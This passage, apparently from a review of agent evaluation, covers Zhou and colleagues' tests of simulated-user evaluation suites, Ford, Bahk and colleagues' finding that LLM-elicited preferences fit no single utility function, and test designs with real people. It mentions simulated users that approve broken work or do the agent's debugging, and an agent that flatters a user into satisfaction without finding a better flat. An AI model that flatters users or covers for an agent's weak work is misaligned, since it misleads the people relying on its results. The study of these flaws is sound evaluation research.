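Several research groups have published methods for judging how good a simulated user is. Zhou and colleagues tested these methods by replaying real work sessions with a language model in the user's place, then making a second version of each replay with one of ten deliberate defects. A sound method should give the defective version a lower score. The researchers also designed their own evaluation suite with three levels.

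| Level | What the new suite checks | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a reference ranking | Favouring one agent; staying critical of a new agent because the original one did badly |
| Population | Whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, for example in how often they report bugs | Approving broken work; stopping too early; revealing every requirement at the start |
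| Single conversation | Whether a simulated user keeps the original user's goal, requirements and manner | Changing the goal; dropping requirements; changing the writing style; switching language; doing the agent's debugging |

Of the four existing suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six defects, VISTA detected five and Sim2Real detected none. None of the four detected users who favoured one agent, although this bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. On VISTA's most successful measure, groups of users told to approve broken work outscored groups without defects about 99% of the time, perhaps because users who accept everything rarely contradict their instructions.

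The new suite caught all ten defects, though the comparison favours it because Zhou and colleagues organised the defects by the same three principles as the suite. It barely caught the users who stopped too early, giving them a lower score in 56% of pairs. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real people do, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic as a group.

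The suite is also poor at telling sound conversations from defective ones. If the threshold lets through 5% of conversations with single-conversation defects, the suite's best measure keeps only 10% of the sound simulated ones. The suite is therefore more useful for comparing simulators than for removing defective conversations from a set.

Zhou and colleagues then used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. None was best at all three levels. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to ranking nine agents as real users did, with about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. One built on the language model Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users but got only about 26 pairs right. A tester who wants to know which agent is better should therefore check the ranking directly, rather than assume that a realistic simulator will rank agents correctly.

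Simulated users often help the agent too much. One of the six simulators included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. In one session, the real user complained that a display wasn't updating, while the simulated user told the agent which line of the program to fix. An agent that can't diagnose problems would look better than it is when tested with such a simulator.

### Preferences invented by a language model

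A tester could also generate the simulated person's preferences by giving a language model a short description of the person and asking it for values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that such values don't fit a single utility function.

They asked each of six models two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One was the most that the described person would pay for an item. The other was how much the price of offer B would have to change for the person to like it exactly as much as offer A. If *V* is the most the person would pay and *p* is the listed price, the answers should satisfy

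$$\text{price change} = (V_B - p_B) - (V_A - p_A).$$

Suppose a model's answers put the most Ana would pay at €1,100 for the far flat and €1,300 for the near one. At rents of €900 and €1,050, she gains €200 from the far flat and €250 from the near one, so the model's answer to a third question should be that the near flat's rent could rise by €50 before she became indifferent between them. If its answer is instead that the rent would have to fall by €20, the answers conflict, because the first two together favour the near flat and the third favours the far one.

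Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and used the averages, so random variation between replies doesn't explain the results. They formed nine groups of questions per model, one for each combination of three descriptions and three kinds of item. For five of the six models, no utility function fitted any of the nine groups. For the sixth, four groups had no utility function that fitted.

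The typical error of the best-fitting function was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger hotel errors don't show that models understand hotels less well. In 2% to 13% of the 48 comparisons per model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

The study includes no human answers, so the models may be no less consistent than the people they stand in for. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets showed that people contradict themselves in similar ways. But a tester who takes preferences from a language model lacks the fixed utility function that the first step of the procedure is meant to supply, and so cannot calculate regret. It is safer to set the utilities in ordinary code, work out each answer from them, add the faults by rule, and use the language model only for the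 wording.

For scoring, *ACCORD* uses fixed rules to check whether a hotel or flight meets each preference. For shopping, it uses a language model as judge because product descriptions vary too much for exact matching.

### Standing in for true preferences

With real people the tester can't set the utility function, and the person's own answers are the thing in doubt. There are partial substitutes.

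The tester can assign people a goal, for example by asking them to act as if a minute were worth €8 a month. Merker and colleagues did this, and Kim and colleagues labelled their clips with a known task in mind. The tester can then calculate regret exactly, but learns little about how well people know their own goals. People acting on an assigned goal also have little reason to bargain with the agent.

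Asking people later whether they are satisfied tests whether the agent achieved its ultimate purpose. After three months in the flat, Ana knows things about the commute she could only guess at before. But she can't compare the flat with ones she never lived in, and she may defend a choice she wouldn't make again. An agent good at flattery could also raise her satisfaction without finding her a better flat. Zhou and colleagues' reference ranking has a similar limitation, because it is based on how real users reacted to each agent's work in conversation.

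Asking people to repeat choices, as described earlier, gives an estimate of the error rate but doesn't reveal any mistake or lie that a person repeats. A more thorough check, practical for a short list, is to let people study every option after the test and choose again, as Viappiani and colleagues did with student flats.

Real stakes give people a reason to answer carefully, and sometimes a reason to mislead the agent. A test of strategic answers therefore needs real stakes, but they don't reveal what the person wants.

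The tester can combine an assigned goal with real money. Suppose each participant earns 8 cents for every minute the agent takes off the commute and loses 1 cent for every extra euro of rent. The near flat then earns the participant 50 cents more than the far one, so the tester knows the right choice and the participant has a reason to care about it. The tester could tell a random half of the participants that the agent tends to spend up to any limit they give, and tell the others that it doesn't. If the first half gave lower limits, the difference would be strategic, because both halves have the same payoffs. None of the tests in this section does this.

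Even this design can't show how an agent handles preferences that people form while answering, because the payoffs replace those preferences. To test that, the tester has to let people choose a flat they will live in, present the same choice again with a different framing before they sign, and ask them some months later how satisfied they are.
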